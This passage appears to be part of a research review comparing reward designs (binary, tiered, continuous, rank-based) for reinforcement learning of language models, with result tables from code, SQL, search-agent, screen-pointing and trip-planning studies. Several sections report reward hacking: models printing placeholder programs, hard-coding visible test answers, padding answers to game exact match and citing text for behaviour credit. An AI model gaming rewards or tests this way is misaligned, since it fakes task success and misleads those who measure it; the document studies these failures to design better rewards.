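This is a clear example of learning failing to start under a top-only reward, but exact matching is an unusually strict standard. Most bugs have many correct repairs, and few of them match the developers' version character for character, so the exact-match reward counts most working repairs as failures. A fairer comparison would have included a binary reward for passing the project's tests.

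Later work also casts doubt on text similarity as a measure of progress. In *Satori-SWE* (2025), training with a text-matching reward reduced syntax errors but did not improve the model's reasoning about the bugs. Training with a learned reward model improved performance significantly but introduced more syntax errors. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compared text similarity with a language model's judgement of whether two repairs do the same thing. Similarity scores below 0.5 tended to be an unreliable training signal, but the language model's judgement remained useful even for repairs that looked quite different from the developers' version.

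## The case for rewarding only the best outputs

Partial credit may also lower the final result. If a partial score rewards something other than progress towards full success, the model gets better at that instead, and a run that rewards only the best outputs can reach a better final result. The pass-rate reward has a small version of this problem when it scores a program that is far from correct above one that is nearly correct. In some other experiments, models learned to collect partial credit without attempting the task.

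### Placeholder programs

In *Agnostics*, Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025) trained models to write programs in languages with little training data, such as Lua, R and Fortran. They ran each program on sample inputs and normally used a binary reward. In one experiment, they also gave a reward of 0.2 to programs that ran without an error but produced a wrong output.

They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 5,369 contest problems in Lua, with groups of 32, and ran the partial reward twice. These are the pass@1 scores:

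| Reward | Held-out problems from the same source | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 24.8% | 23.0% |
| With 0.2 for running, first run | 13.3% | 18.6% |
| With 0.2 for running, second run | 15.6% | 20.2% |

During training, the average credit from the 0.2 tier rose faster than credit for full success. The models often announced a "draft" answer and wrote a program that ignored the problem, such as one that printed only "0". The team also tried rewarding programs that passed just the tests shown in the prompt, and the models hard-coded the answers to those tests.

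A short calculation shows why a placeholder is attractive. Suppose an honest attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p and crashes with probability c, and otherwise runs but gives a wrong output. Its expected reward is p + 0.2(1 − p − c), while a placeholder earns 0.2 every time. The honest attempt is worth more only if

p > c/4

A model whose programs crash 40% of the time has to solve the problem more than 10% of the time before real attempts earn more than programs that always run but solve nothing. That rate is hard to reach early in training, in a language the model writes poorly. GRPO makes this worse because, in a group without a correct program, dividing by the standard deviation gives the 0.2 for running as much weight as a 1 would have. The same policy can still be best with or without partial credit, but the runs with partial credit stopped improving far from it.

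The held-out set has only 105 problems, so the scores correspond to about 26 solved problems compared with 14 and 16. The gap is large but comes from a single binary run. On LiveCodeBench, two other binary runs with the same group size and sampling temperature scored 19.9% and 21.6%, which overlaps with the partial-credit runs. The harm is therefore much clearer on the held-out set than on LiveCodeBench.

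A defender of graded rewards can reply that this score was badly chosen. Under a pass-rate reward, a program that prints "0" would get credit only on tests where 0 is the right answer.

### Nearly the right columns

A more carefully designed partial score also did worse than exact matching. *ACE-SQL* (Chen, Jian and colleagues, 2026) trained one 8-billion-parameter model to do two jobs in text-to-SQL, the task of turning a question into an SQL database query. The model acts as a retriever, which lists the database columns the question needs, and as a generator, which writes the query using only those columns.

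Their system records which sets of columns appear in the generator's correct queries, and the most frequent set for each question becomes the retriever's target. With the exact-match reward, the retriever earns credit only for hitting this target exactly. The graded alternative was

reward = coverage − 0.5 × noise

Coverage is the largest share of any one recorded successful set that the selection includes. Noise is the share of selected columns that appear in none of those sets.

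| Training | Retriever | Full pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 61.5% | 63.6% |
| Exact-match reward | 64.2% | 65.3% |
| Graded reward | 62.3% | 62.1% |

The retriever's score is the share of questions that a separate, fixed model answered correctly when given the columns the retriever chose. The exact-match reward raised this score by 2.7 points. The graded reward raised it by 0.8 points but lowered the full pipeline's score by 1.5. That loss is only about 23 of the 1,534 test questions, but the full pipeline scored 3.2 points higher with the exact-match reward than with the graded reward, a difference of about 49 questions.

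The graded formula gives partial credit to incomplete selections and can give full credit to selections with unnecessary columns. Suppose the successful queries used either columns A, B and C or columns A, D and E. Selecting only A and B earns 2/3, although every successful query needs at least one more column. Selecting all five earns the full 1, even though the generator doesn't need them all, because the selection covers a successful set completely and no column counts as noise. Chen and colleagues suspect that the model settled on plausible but incomplete selections.

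They also offer an explanation that has little to do with the quality of the score. The retriever and generator share the same parameters, and the graded reward gave the retriever a learning signal far more often than the binary reward gave the generator one. The retriever's gradients stayed about twice as large as the generator's for much of training and may have crowded out the generator's learning. This could explain the pipeline's loss, but it is a less convincing explanation for the retriever's own small gain, since the retriever received the larger updates.

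### Search agents rewarded for word overlap

A search agent answers a question by querying a search engine and reading the results. The strict reward is exact match with a reference answer. The usual graded reward is the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the answer's words that are in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's words that are in the answer). If the reference is "Barack Obama" and the agent answers "President Barack Obama", the exact-match reward is 0, but the F1 score is 0.8 because precision is 2/3 and recall is 1.

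Verma trained a 4-billion-parameter agent with F1, which gives partial credit, as the only reward. The agent began to send many nearly identical queries without answering any better, training collapsed, and Verma stopped the run at about step 600. Runs with additional rewards and penalties for search behaviour did not collapse. The collapse is weak evidence against partial credit, because the ablations include no run trained on exact match alone. Verma's explanation, that any single reward eventually stops providing a useful gradient, would apply to exact match too.

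The additional rewards caused a clearer failure. When Verma added them to F1, the training score rose to about 0.50 by step 1,000, but average exact match on held-out questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. The agent earned credit for behaviour that looked careful, such as citing retrieved text, whether or not its answers were right. Verma then multiplied the behaviour terms by F1 · σ(F1), where σ is the logistic function. This factor is 0 for an answer with no overlap, 0.31 at an F1 of 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer. *SAAS* (2026) is stricter and counts a term for search behaviour only if F1 is exactly 1. Both designs restrict credit for side goals but keep partial credit for the answer itself.

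Such a gate doesn't always help. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a bonus for correct answers that was largest when the model reasoned in 30 words or fewer. The model almost stopped reasoning and got 1,270 of 1,319 questions wrong. But only three of the 50 rewards in that study left the model far below the baseline, which suggests that failures this severe depend on the particular score.

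Controlled comparisons of F1 and exact match disagree. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter agent with each reward and tested it on seven question-answering benchmarks:

| Reward | Exact match on the tests | F1 on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 39.1% | 47.1% |
| Exact match | 42.2% | 49.6% |
| F1 with penalties | 42.9% | 52.5% |

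The agent trained on F1 did worse than the one trained on exact match, even when scored on F1. It had gradually stopped giving answers, while its accuracy on the questions it did answer held fairly steady. The researchers point out that giving no answer gets a reward of zero, the same as a wrong answer. But this is also true of exact match, so it doesn't explain why only the F1 run collapsed. Deducting 0.1 for never searching and 0.1 for never answering fixed the problem and put the agent trained on F1 ahead. The comparison would be fairer if the exact-match run had included the same penalties.

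Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, found the reverse with a model of 0.8 billion parameters. They trained the model with each reward on three random seeds and compared the best checkpoints from the first 180 steps. The exact-match score averaged 27.1% with the exact-match reward and 30.5% with the F1 reward, and the exact-match reward came last at every seed. Much of the gap came from attempts that never finished. Failing to answer is not unique to partial-credit rewards, since on questions that needed several searches, 22.8% of attempts ended without an answer under the exact-match reward, compared with 12.7% under F1.

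In the longest of these runs, the exact-match agent recovered from 24.9% to 31.8%, while the F1 agent reached 35.2% and was still improving. Jayadas and colleagues can't rule out that the exact-match agent was only learning more slowly. *R1-Searcher* (2025) also reports better final results with F1. *ZeroSearch* (2025) switched to F1 because its agent exploited the exact-match reward by writing very long answers that were likely to include the right one. That would work only if the check accepted any answer containing the reference answer, so a top-only reward can also be exploited if its test for success is loose.

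### Why errors among the best outputs cost more

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, give a theoretical reason to concentrate on the best outputs. They consider open-ended requests, such as medical questions, where no program can check the answer and the reward is an imperfect measure of quality. Training includes a penalty of strength β for drifting from the starting model, so the best policy again multiplies the starting model's probability for each output by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

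They measure true quality as an output's rank among the starting model's outputs, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The imperfect reward uses the same scale but may put the outputs in the wrong order. Under these assumptions, the drift depends only on β and not on the order, so rewards with different errors can be compared at equal drift. The win rate, the chance that the trained model's output beats one from the starting model, is

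win rate = ∫₀¹ q(u) · e^(u/β) du / (β(e^(1/β) − 1))

where q(u) is the true quality of the output that the reward places at rank u. The exponential gives the top ranks most of the weight. At β = 0.2, the top tenth of the ranking carries 40% of the weight and the bottom half carries 8%.

The formula gives these win rates for a reward that ranks everything correctly, one that reverses the order within the top half, and one that reverses it within the bottom half:

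| β | All correct | Top half reversed | Bottom half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 56% | 57% |
| 0.2 | 81% | 63% | 79% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 55% | 95% |

A smaller β lets the model move further from its starting point. While the model stays close, errors in how the reward ranks the top outputs have little effect. As it moves further away, errors in the bottom half of the ranking stop mattering, and the win rate first rises and then falls because the model increasingly produces outputs that the reward wrongly ranks highest.

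Zhang and colleagues plotted win rate against drift for several patterns of reward error. A reward that ranked only the top 10% of outputs correctly soon approached the best possible curve. When the reward ranked the top 40% correctly, even the lowest achievable win rates were close to the best possible.

This supports top-only rewards less than it may seem to. The theorem assumes that the reward keeps distinguishing between outputs, whereas a binary reward gives all successful outputs the same score. If anything, the theorem supports finer grading among the best. It also describes the policy that ideal training would reach, not how training gets there. Errors in the low scores can therefore seriously hinder training even when they barely affect the best policy. By the theorem's logic, the 0.2 for placeholder programs should have done little harm, since correct programs still scored highest.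 It did harm because most of the sampled programs were poor, so the ranking among them determined many of the updates.

The practical half of the paper uses rubrics, which are lists of weighted yes-or-no criteria specific to each prompt. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that an answer meets. GPT-4.1 wrote a first version of each rubric, then compared two good answers and added criteria that distinguished them. In one medical case, two answers tied until the rubric required a mention of urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis. In the repeated version, the system scores a pool of answers with the current rubric and uses the top two to refine it again.

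The team trained an 8-billion-parameter base model with each kind of rubric. Accuracy in the table is how often a rubric agreed with GPT-4.1 about which of two answers was better, with ties counted as errors. The win rates are against a stronger version of the same model.

| Answers used to refine the rubric | Accuracy, strong answers | Accuracy, weak answers | Win rate, health | Win rate, finance |
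|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3% | 66.2% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| One pair from a weaker model | 42.2% | 67.9% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| One pair from a stronger model | 45.8% | 66.7% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Four pairs from a stronger model | 49.2% | 68.9% | 31.4% | 48.9% |
| Four pairs from several strong models | 47.9% | 69.8% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

The most informative comparison is between the two single-pair rubrics. The pair from the stronger model made the rubric better at judging strong answers and slightly worse at judging weak ones, and training with that rubric gave better results. The last row fits the theory less well because accuracy on strong answers fell while win rates rose. In longer runs, models trained with the cruder rubrics peaked early and then declined, while those trained with the most refined rubrics kept their gains for much longer.

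The researchers used GPT-4.1 both to write the rubrics and to judge the win rates because they wanted to test how well a rubric captures one judge's preferences. Scores on a health benchmark with expert-written criteria also rose, from 0.300 with the first rubric to 0.351 with the most refined one. But every reward in the experiment was graded, so the results show the value of scoring the best outputs accurately, not the effect of removing partial credit.

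### Training only on the best samples

The most extreme way to favour the best outputs is to discard all the others. RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning), a form of rejection sampling, does this in rounds. In each round, the model writes several answers to each prompt, then trains to imitate only those with the highest reward. GRPO with a binary reward is less extreme because it also trains on failed answers, making them less likely.

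Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, compared such methods on mathematics problems, using four answers per prompt and tuning each method's settings. RAFT++, their improved version, corrects for answers that come from a slightly outdated model and clips large updates. The scores are averages over three benchmarks.

| Method | Learns from failures | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
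|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | No | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | No | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| PPO | Yes | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | Yes | 56.3% | 28.4% |

Training on successes alone was faster than GRPO for roughly the first 100 to 200 iterations. The variety of the model's outputs then shrank quickly, which left it less to explore, and GRPO finished slightly ahead, by 0.2 and 0.8 points. Critics of partial credit expect it to produce this pattern of a fast start and a slightly lower finish, but here the pattern came from training only on successes.

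Learning from failures didn't always help. Xiong and colleagues also tried a fixed baseline, with +1 for correct answers and −1 for wrong ones. Training on prompts where every answer was wrong did significant damage, and most of GRPO's advantage over this method came from ignoring those prompts. But Nie and colleagues got large gains from a fixed baseline on easier problems, so the value of training on such prompts seems to depend on the setting.

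Smaller models can do much worse without failures to learn from. In *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?* (2026), both RAFT and a version of GRPO that kept only positive advantages ended up performing worse than ordinary GRPO. When either method was used to train a 0.5-billion-parameter model, the model's reward and output length collapsed within 20 steps. On an arithmetic puzzle, models trained with these two methods stopped reasoning and wrote only a final answer, whereas models trained with ordinary GRPO learned to re-examine their intermediate results.

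Good samples may also be too rare to collect in advance. In Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues' Fortran experiment, the original model produced 158 correct programs in about 172,000 attempts (0.09%). GRPO with a binary reward produced 11,400 in the same number of attempts, because the model improved during training. This result is evidence against sampling once from a fixed model, but weaker evidence against RAFT, which samples again in each round. It also shows that a strict reward can get training started from a very low average success rate.

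### The disagreement over SQL

Researchers have built both kinds of reward for text-to-SQL. The simplest reward runs the generated query and checks whether its result matches that of a reference query. *Think2SQL* (2025) argues that this signal is often zero for smaller models, and *Progress-SQL* (2026) calls it highly sparse. The 2025 system Reasoning-SQL adds four partial scores to it. According to *Reward Blindness* (2026), these measure whether the query uses the right tables and columns, how many short word sequences it shares with the reference, whether its syntax is valid, and how a language model rates it.

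*Think2SQL* instead compares the tables the two queries return. It gives credit for the share of requested cells that appear in the result, the share of returned cells that were requested, and returning about the right number of rows. The survey *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) concludes from this work that fine-grained rewards are important for difficult questions.

*Arctic-Text2SQL-R1* (2025) argues for a simple reward, on the grounds that elaborate partial rewards distract the model and make training less stable. Its reward is 1 for a matching result, 0.1 for a query that runs but returns the wrong result, and 0 otherwise. *Reward Blindness* lists this as a pure execution reward, but the 0.1 makes it tiered, and it has the same form as the reward that produced placeholder programs in Lua. The incentive to write placeholders is weaker here for two reasons. If p is the chance that a real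 attempt is correct and c the chance that it crashes, the attempt has a higher expected reward than a placeholder once p exceeds c/9, compared with c/4 in Lua. Models that know SQL well also probably write fewer queries that crash.

| Design | What earns partial credit | Can a correct query score below the maximum? |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning-SQL | Resemblance to the reference query, valid syntax, a model's opinion | Yes |
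| *Think2SQL* | Overlap between the returned tables | No |
| *Arctic-Text2SQL-R1* | Running without an error | No |

The last column matters because many correct queries don't resemble the reference. Chen and colleagues found that 19.1% to 42.3% of correct queries, depending on question difficulty, used different columns from the reference. A reward for resemblance wrongly ranks these below other correct queries. These errors occur among the best outputs, where errors do the most harm according to the formula in *Chasing the Tail*. A reward that compares returned tables can misrank only incorrect queries.

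The published scores of these systems can't show which reward is better, because the systems also differ in their models and training data. The comparison in *ACE-SQL* is the closest to a controlled test, but it graded the choice of columns, not the finished query.

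## Whether a few tiers work better than a continuous scale

One view is that grading partial success more finely helps only up to a point. A binary reward misses real differences between outputs, but a continuous scale also captures differences that are mostly luck, which training then reinforces. A few tiers might keep the useful differences and drop the rest.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) make the fullest case for this view in *SSL*, which presents their method, Sweet Spot Learning.

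### How Sweet Spot Learning builds its tiers

The reward for an attempt is

R = C + α · Ŝ

C is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Ŝ is a tiered score between 0 and 1 for how close the attempt came to an ideal solution, and α sets its weight (0.2 in the experiments). To find Ŝ, the method scores each step for closeness, averages the scores and places the average in one of a few fixed zones. All attempts in the same zone get the same Ŝ.

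In the screen-pointing version, the model sees a screenshot and an instruction and must click the correct button or icon. The method centres a bell curve on the target's rectangle and divides it into four zones. For a button 60 pixels wide, a vertically centred click earns 1.20 within 10 pixels of the centre, 1.15 between 10 and 20 pixels, and 1.10 from there to the edge. Clicks in the corners earn 1.05. The tiers only distinguish between successful clicks, because every click outside the button earns nothing, however close it is, just as it would under a hit-or-miss reward.

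Failed attempts at mazes and Sudoku puzzles earn partial credit. The method divides the grid into nine blocks and compares each with the reference solution. A block scores 1 if at least 75% of its cells match, 0.67 from 50%, 0.33 from 25% and 0 below that, and the attempt's score is the average over the blocks. A failed attempt can earn a reward of at most 0.2, while a successful one earns at least 1. The tiers are generous. A Sudoku grid with seven correct digits in every block gets the full block score, although 18 of its 81 digits are wrong. The average of nine blocks can take 28 values, so unless the method groups those values into tiers again, this reward is closer to a continuous scale than to a few tiers.

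### Results against binary and continuous rewards

Wu and colleagues used GRPO to train models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. They took their continuous reward for screen tasks from an earlier paper, *GUI-G²*, and used the share of matching cells as the continuous reward for puzzles. The screen-task scores below are averages of three measures: how often the model chose the right type of action, how accurately it pointed, and how often it got the whole step right.

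| Test | Model size | Binary | Continuous | Tiered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short screen tasks | 3 billion | 75.6% | 79.2% | 82.4% |
| Short screen tasks | 7 billion | 82.0% | 83.7% | 85.3% |
| Long screen tasks | 3 billion | 49.8% | 52.5% | 57.1% |
| Long screen tasks | 7 billion | 55.0% | 55.1% | 56.9% |
| Maze | 3 billion | 55.8% | 62.3% | 72.5% |
| Maze | 7 billion | 85.7% | 85.9% | 86.6% |
| Sudoku | 3 billion | 15.5% | 17.3% | 31.0% |
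| Sudoku | 7 billion | 44.7% | 45.0% | 45.4% |

The tiered reward came first in every comparison. Its lead was large for the smaller model and under one point for the larger model on both puzzles. The Sudoku test has only 100 puzzles, but over three runs with the smaller model, the tiered reward's lead over the continuous reward was statistically significant for short screen tasks, long screen tasks and puzzles.

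The binary runs may have been weak, however. GUI-R1 is an earlier model trained with a binary reward on the collection from which Wu and colleagues took their screen data. It scored 80.9% on the short tasks at 3 billion parameters and 83.3% at 7 billion. The tiered reward's lead over GUI-R1 is 1.5 points for the smaller model and 2.0 for the larger one, compared with 6.8 and 3.3 over the binary runs. The smaller model also did oddly well on a set of short Android tasks, where it got 81.5% of steps right after tiered training, while the larger model got only 70.7%.

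The researchers also report that the smaller model needed 40% of the training examples to match the binary run on the short screen tasks, which they call 2.5 times the data efficiency. This comparison uses the same binary baseline, so it may also overstate the improvement.

### Small differences as noise

The argument against continuous scores is that they can make training respond to chance differences. For example, clicks 45 and 50 pixels from the target's centre might differ in score by 0.02 to 0.05. If one score is just above the group's average and the other just below, training reinforces the first click and discourages the second. Tiers would usually give both clicks the same score. In measurements on the smaller model, the gradient's variance with the continuous reward was 2.1 times its variance with four tiers on screen tasks, and 3.5 times on puzzles.

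These ratios are weaker evidence than they seem, because variance depends on the scale of the reward. Multiplying every reward by 1.5 makes the variance 2.25 times as large without making the updates less reliable, because the useful part of the gradient grows too. The *GUI-G²* reward, as published, runs from 0 to 2, and the tiered one runs from 0 to 1.2. Wu and colleagues don't report how large the useful part was under each reward. Subtracting the group's average doesn't enlarge small differences between rewards. GRPO's division by the standard deviation can, but the paper's formulas omit that step.

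Tiers also create arbitrary differences. On the 60-pixel button, clicks 9 and 11 pixels from the centre get different rewards, while clicks at 11 and 19 pixels get the same one.

The best evidence on fineness comes from varying the number of tiers on the screen tasks. These are averages over both model sizes and both task lengths:

| Reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| Binary | 65.6% |
| Two tiers | 66.9% |
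| Four tiers | 70.5% |
| Eight tiers | 69.6% |
| Continuous | 67.6% |

Two tiers barely improved on the binary reward, and four did best. Eight tiers within a single button are already close to a continuous scale, yet they scored only 0.9 points lower than four, while the continuous reward scored 2.9 points lower. Most of the continuous reward's deficit therefore probably comes from other differences between the rewards. The *GUI-G²* reward gives credit for near misses and has no separate bonus for a hit, and the continuous puzzle reward, as the paper describes it, has no bonus for a full solution. The study doesn't include a run with the same formula and a continuous score, C + αS, which would have isolated the effect of the tiers.

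### The alignment condition

Wu and colleagues also offer a theorem. Let u be the direction in which the binary reward moves the model's parameters on average, which is the direction that raises the success rate fastest. Let ℓ be the gradient of an attempt's log-probability, and S its closeness score before the cut into tiers. The condition is

Cov(S, ℓ · u) ≥ 0

The theorem applies when making high-scoring attempts more likely does not, on average, make success less likely. In that case, the signal-to-noise ratio along u (the average update along u divided by its standard deviation) is at least as high with the closeness score as with the binary reward.

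The theorem applies to a well-aligned score but doesn't show that any particular score is aligned. Critics dispute that partial-credit scores meet this condition. In the code experiments of Li and colleagues, programs with higher pass rates often took approaches that led away from a correct solution.

The proof also has a gap. The average update along u becomes

Cov(C, ℓ · u) + α · Cov(S, ℓ · u)

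which is at least as large as before. But the extra score also changes the variance, and the proof only shows that the variance can't grow without limit. If the covariance with S is exactly zero, the condition holds and the signal stays the same, yet the added score can increase the noise and lower the ratio. Since the proof uses the uncut score, it can't favour tiers over a continuous scale either. And if the model never solves a prompt, the binary reward gives no direction u for that prompt, so the theorem doesn't cover the cases where partial credit is most needed.

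A closeness score can be misleading in Sudoku. In about 8% of training attempts, the model scored above 0.7 on the blocks but failed the puzzle, typically because it repeated digits in a row or column spanning several blocks. The researchers recommend tracking the share of such attempts and keeping α between 0.1 and 0.3. The smaller model still doubled its Sudoku score, so a partly misleading closeness score can be useful if full success earns a much larger reward.

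### Smooth rewards for pointing at a screen

Other work on screen pointing partly supports continuous rewards. *GUI-G²* (Tang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 100,000 examples. The model draws a rectangle around the target, and the reward falls smoothly as the rectangle's centre moves away from the target's centre. A rectangle centred one button-width to the side still earns 0.14 for position. A second reward term measures how well the two shapes overlap. The test, ScreenSpot-v2, counts an answer as correct if its centre lies inside the target.

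| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 88.8% |
| Hit or miss | 87.4% |
| Smooth inside the target, zero outside | 88.4% |
| Smooth everywhere | 93.3% |

Making the reward smooth inside the target gained one point, and extending it to misses gained another 4.9. This conflicts with the results of Wu and colleagues, whose tiers beat the *GUI-G²* reward even though they give no reward for a miss. The two studies differ in their data and in whether the model gives a point or a rectangle. The hit-or-miss run also ended below the untrained model, so its setup may have had some other problem, and the smooth reward's true advantage may be smaller than 5.9 points.

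Lian, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *UI-AGILE*, use a reward that is 0 for a miss and, inside the target, rises smoothly to 2 at the centre. They argue that a hit-or-miss reward teaches the model where a button ends instead of where its middle is. But when Lei, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *GUI-Spotlight*, tested a similar centre bonus against a hit-or-miss reward, accuracy after convergence was marginally lower with the bonus. Their model could zoom into parts of the screen, and both runs also rewarded zooming in on the right area.

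It makes sense that grading the hits has a small effect when a test counts any hit as correct, because aiming closer to the centre only adds a margin of safety. On two pure pointing tests, Wu and colleagues' tiers were also only 0.5 to 1.7 points ahead of the continuous reward. Credit for near misses can have a larger effect because it gives the model something to learn from in groups without a hit.

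### Spacing the steps

Besides choosing the number of steps, a team has to decide how much each is worth. Sweet Spot Learning spaces its tiers evenly. The medal reward of Zhou and colleagues pays most for an early step, submitting a valid file. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RefineRL*, do the opposite for programming problems:

R = (k / T)²

T is the number of tests, and k is the number the program passes before its first failure. Squaring makes late progress worth more:

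| Share passed before the first failure | Gain, linear reward | Gain, squared reward |
|---|---|---|
| From 50% to 60% | 0.10 | 0.36 − 0.25 = 0.11 |
| From 90% to 100% | 0.10 | 1.00 − 0.81 = 0.19 |

Under GRPO, the spacing matters only in groups with three or more different rewards. Suppose one of four programs fails the first test, two get halfway and one passes everything. With the linear reward, the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. With the squared reward, they are −1.00, −0.33, −0.33 and 1.67. Squaring makes the halfway programs less likely once the model has found a full solution, but still rewards them when the rest of the group does worse.

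Squaring also favours bold strategies. In the earlier example of a certain silver worth 0.6 against an even chance of gold, squaring would cut silver to 0.36 and make the bold strategy better. Higher powers would favour bold strategies even more, and as the power grows, the reward approaches pass-or-fail.

Fu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model with each reward, and part of the training was revising its own earlier programs. They tested each trained model on two sets of LiveCodeBench problems, with a single attempt and with up to 16 rounds of revision.

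| Reward | Older set, one attempt | Newer set, one attempt | Older set, revisions | Newer set, revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 62.7% | 55.2% | 71.3% | 62.1% |
| Pass or fail | 64.2% | 55.4% | 70.6% | 61.4% |
| Linear | 68.2% | 59.9% | 74.0% | 65.1% |
| Squared | 70.4% | 61.6% | 76.0% | 67.8% |

The squared reward beat the linear one by 1.7 to 2.8 points, or about three to five problems per set. Each score is an average over 16 test runs, but the comparison covers only one model, so random variation between training runs could explain some of the gap.

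The larger gap is between pass-or-fail and the other two rewards, and it contradicts the code experiments in which a binary reward did as well as partial credit. The training prompts may partly explain the difference. About 44% of them started from one of the model's own failed programs, which probably meant more hard problems and more flat groups under pass-or-fail. The partial scores also differ, because Li and colleagues counted all the tests a program passed, while Fu and colleagues stopped at the first failure. The order of the tests therefore affects Fu and colleagues' reward, which is 0 for a program that fails only the first of ten tests and 0.81 for one that fails only the last.

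### Rewards by rank

A team can avoid choosing the spacing by using only the order of the outputs within each group. Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, do this for summaries, chat and instruction following, where a reward model gives the scores. Such models learn from pairs of answers that people have compared, so their judgement of which answer is better may be more reliable than the size of the gap. The best of G outputs gets an advantage of 2, the worst gets −2, and the rest are evenly spaced:

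advantage = 2 − 4 · (rank − 1) / (G − 1)

The paper gives this example of a group of five:

| Reward | GRPO advantage | Rank advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 1.71 | 2 |
| 0.1 | −0.20 | 1 |
| 0.0 | −0.26 | 0 |
| −0.1 | −0.33 | −1 |
| −1.0 | −0.92 | −2 |

Ranking keeps one extreme score from dominating the group, but it also discards the information that the first output was far better than the second. It treats the three middle outputs as clearly different even though they are almost equal, whereas tiers would merge them. Which method is better depends on whether small differences in score reflect real differences in quality.

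In six comparisons with models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, training with ranks reached GRPO's final reward on held-out prompts in 50% to 70% of the steps GRPO took. When GPT-5 compared summaries from the two 8-billion-parameter models at the same training step, it chose the rank-trained model's summary 52% to 61% of the time.

Larger updates may explain much of the speed-up. For groups of eight, the average squared advantage is 1.71 with ranks and 1 with GRPO, and Choi and colleagues show that this makes the model drift from its starting point faster. On the summary task, training with ranks matched GRPO's final reward after 250, 125 and 100 steps for the three model sizes, and its final drift after 275, 125 and 100. The two methods therefore reached about the same reward at equal drift, and GRPO with larger updates might have been just as fast.

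A reward based only on rank loses more information when a program can check the answers, because the best of eight wrong answers gets the same reward as the best answer in a group with correct ones. *From Absolute to Relative* (Niu, He and colleagues, 2026) compared such a reward with one that gives the usual 0 or 1 for correctness plus up to 0.1 for rank. Both rewards rank correct answers above wrong ones, favour shorter correct answers and use a reward model to settle the remaining order.

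| Model size | Test | GRPO, binary | Rank only | Correctness plus rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | Mathematics | 53.4% | 55.5% | 55.4% |
| 1.5 billion | Logic puzzles | 12.5% | 18.8% | 24.8% |
| 8 billion | Mathematics | 62.9% | 64.1% | 65.9% |
| 8 billion | Logic puzzles | 54.3% | 61.9% | 64.8% |

Keeping the correctness score helped in three of the four comparisons and made almost no difference in the other. Both rank-based rewards beat the binary one, but they also used a 7-billion-parameter reward model, so the gain doesn't come from ranking alone. A test on writing tasks better isolates the effect of ranking. Replacing the scores of two existing reward models with ranks raised the result by 0.8 and 1.6 points on a benchmark where GRPO with the raw scores reached about 73.

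Performance on mathematics fell when Niu and colleagues gave rank too much weight. It also fell, from an average of 47.1% to 45.7%, when the ranking no longer put correct answers first. As a safeguard, their method caps the advantage of a wrong answer at 0.001, so in a group where every answer is wrong, the ranking can make the worst answers less likely but can barely make the best ones more likely.

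## Whether the model can already reach the top score

The experiments may disagree partly because their models differ in how often they earn the top reward before training. A model that already earns it occasionally can learn from that reward alone, so grading should mainly speed up its learning, but a model that almost never earns it may need a graded reward to learn at all. *T1* (2026), a report on agents that carry out tasks in a computer terminal, says that complete successes were too rare to teach the model anything, so the team rewarded it for the number of checks it passed.

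Clay and colleagues varied the model's starting success rate and the reward separately. On the AIME problem, the graded reward beat the top-only reward by 82 points when the model started with a success rate of 3.9%. They then trained a copy of the model on the correct answer first, which raised its starting rate to 26.6%. That copy reached 85.9% with the top-only reward and 86.7% with the graded one, a gap of less than one point. Both of their tasks had a single target, so a broader test is more informative.

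### Planning trips with four rewards

TravelPlanner is a benchmark in which an agent searches databases of flights, restaurants and places to stay, then writes a travel plan. The plan succeeds only if it follows eight common-sense rules, such as never repeating a restaurant, and meets all the traveller's demands, such as a budget.

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, trained models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on this task using four rewards. The most finely graded one adds up five numbers between 0 and 1:

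reward = (share of rules followed) + (share of demands met) + (1 if all rules followed) + (1 if all demands met) + (1 if both)

A coarser reward drops the two shares, and the success-only reward keeps only the last term. The fourth option is a schedule that uses the fine reward for the first two passes through the training queries, the coarse reward for the next two, and the success-only reward for the fifth. A plan that meets every demand but breaks one of the eight rules scores 2.875 out of 5 under the fine reward, 1 out of 3 under the coarse reward, and 0 under the success-only reward.

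Before reinforcement learning, the team trained every model to imitate 1,198 successful attempts by a much larger model. This raised the success rate on test queries from at most 0.1% to 6.9%, 12.2% and 19.7% for the three model sizes. If all queries were equally hard, 44%, 65% and 83% of groups of eight attempts would contain at least one success. The true shares were probably lower because difficulty varies, but many groups still contained a success that the model could learn from under the success-only reward.

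The table gives the success rate on 1,000 test queries and the average score on seven question-answering benchmarks. The benchmarks required searching Wikipedia, and the models had not trained on them.

| Test | Model size | Before RL | Fine | Coarse | Success-only | Schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trips | 1.5 billion | 6.9% | 33.1% | 30.1% | 33.8% | 34.9% |
| Trips | 3 billion | 12.2% | 47.0% | 48.2% | 46.6% | 49.9% |
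| Trips | 7 billion | 19.7% | 62.8% | 58.9% | 60.9% | 57.0% |
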